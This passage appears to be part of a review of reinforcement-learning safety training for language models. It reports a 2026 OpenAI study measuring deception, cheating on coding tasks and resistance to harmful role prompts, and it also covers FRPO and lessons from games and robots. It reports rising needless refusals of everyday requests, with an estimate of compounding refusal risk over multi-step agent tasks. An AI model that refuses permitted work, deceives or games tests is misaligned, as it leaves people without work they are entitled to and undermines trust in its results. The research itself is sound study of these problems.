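Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested a mild form of safety training at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They wrote criteria for 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks, and used a language model to generate realistic conversations that test these traits. These conversations made up 5% of one model's training data, and the other 95% was ordinary reinforcement-learning data. A comparison model trained only on ordinary data, with the same starting point and amount of computation.

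The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, which measure things such as deception, cheating on coding tasks and the quality of health advice. The average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. Training on the same conversations but rewarding general helpfulness produced no significant improvement on any of the ten benchmarks checked, so the gains seem to come from the rewards rather than the conversations.

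These benchmarks mostly test conduct and the quality of advice. They don't measure how well an agent learns or performs in an unfamiliar environment, so a gain on them is not comparable with the 3-point gains of the Qwen agents. The evidence on ability comes from four other tests in the full paper by Jagadeesh and colleagues:

| Test | Comparison model | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 71.5% | 76.2% |
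| HMMT, competition mathematics | 66.2% | 71.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 23.4% | 30.5% |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% |

The gains in science and software engineering are statistically significant, but the other two gains could be due to chance. The paper does not explain why training for good conduct would make a model better at software engineering. Its margins of error cover differences between test questions but not between training runs, so a second pair of models might show smaller gains or none. The results are still evidence that the training does not greatly lower test scores.

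On the conduct benchmarks, the refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9%, and some of those refusals were appropriate because many of the prompts are requests for something harmful. On everyday conversations, it rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. The paper does not report how many of these refusals were needless, but it acknowledges that the model became somewhat more conservative in ordinary use. When the researchers compared only responses where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 benchmarks.

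A small increase in refusals could matter more for agents. If an agent had an extra 1.2% chance of refusing at each step, independently of the other steps, it would have a 45% chance of at least one extra refusal in a 50-step task. Real refusals probably cluster on certain tasks, so this calculation overstates the effect for most tasks and understates it for a few.

OpenAI also tested whether the model would resist instructions to behave badly. The researchers placed a description of a role before each conversation and averaged the scores on five health and mental-health benchmarks:

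| Role | Comparison model | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Gives bad medical advice | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Gives harmful mental-health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Gives careful medical advice | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful roles did much less damage to the trait-trained model than to the other model, while the helpful role improved both by about the same amount. This suggests that the trait-trained model was not ignoring all role instructions, since it would then have gained nothing from the helpful role. The evidence that the model can still be steered in ordinary ways is narrower than the evidence that it resists harmful roles, because it comes from only one helpful role and the instruction-following test.

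The trait-trained model also resisted later training on bad medical advice. Its score on a general test of misaligned behaviour fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had received no reinforcement learning. As Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, the difference might therefore come from reinforcement learning in general.

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) addresses the same weakness with FRPO, a method closer to worst-case training. FRPO is designed to keep a model's reward high when later fine-tuning changes the model by up to a chosen KL distance, so the uncertainty set consists of altered versions of the model instead of altered environments. After fine-tuning, models trained with FRPO kept higher safety and helpfulness rewards than models trained with GRPO. The two groups scored similarly on tests of ability, so the extra robustness did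 not clearly reduce ability. Because both methods trained models for safety, this comparison does not show whether safety training itself reduces ability.

### Lessons from games and robots

Several findings from games and robots also hold for language-model agents. Large gains in the training environment poorly predict gains in unseen ones, and agents come to depend on anything that is always present in training. Adding irrelevant variation to training often helps, although no single change helps in every case.

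Korkmaz's findings about distorted action values do not carry over directly to language models trained with GRPO, which has no network that estimates the value of each action. These models could still show a related problem if safety training taught them to treat similarly worded harmless and harmful requests alike. The increase in refusals of everyday requests may be a mild example.

Results about learning from scratch also transfer poorly to language models. A penalty for moving away from the starting model makes sense only if that model is already capable. An untrained Atari network plays almost at random, so the same penalty would mostly stop it from learning. Pretraining gives a language model most of its general ability, so a regulariser can help simply by limiting how much reinforcement learning changes the model.

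This difference depends on pretraining rather than on language. The robot model that learned to pick up a can without forgetting how to use drawers had also been pretrained on a large and varied dataset. The simulated walkers and Atari agents in most of the robustness experiments had no pretraining, so their losses are a poor guide to how much a pretrained robot would lose.
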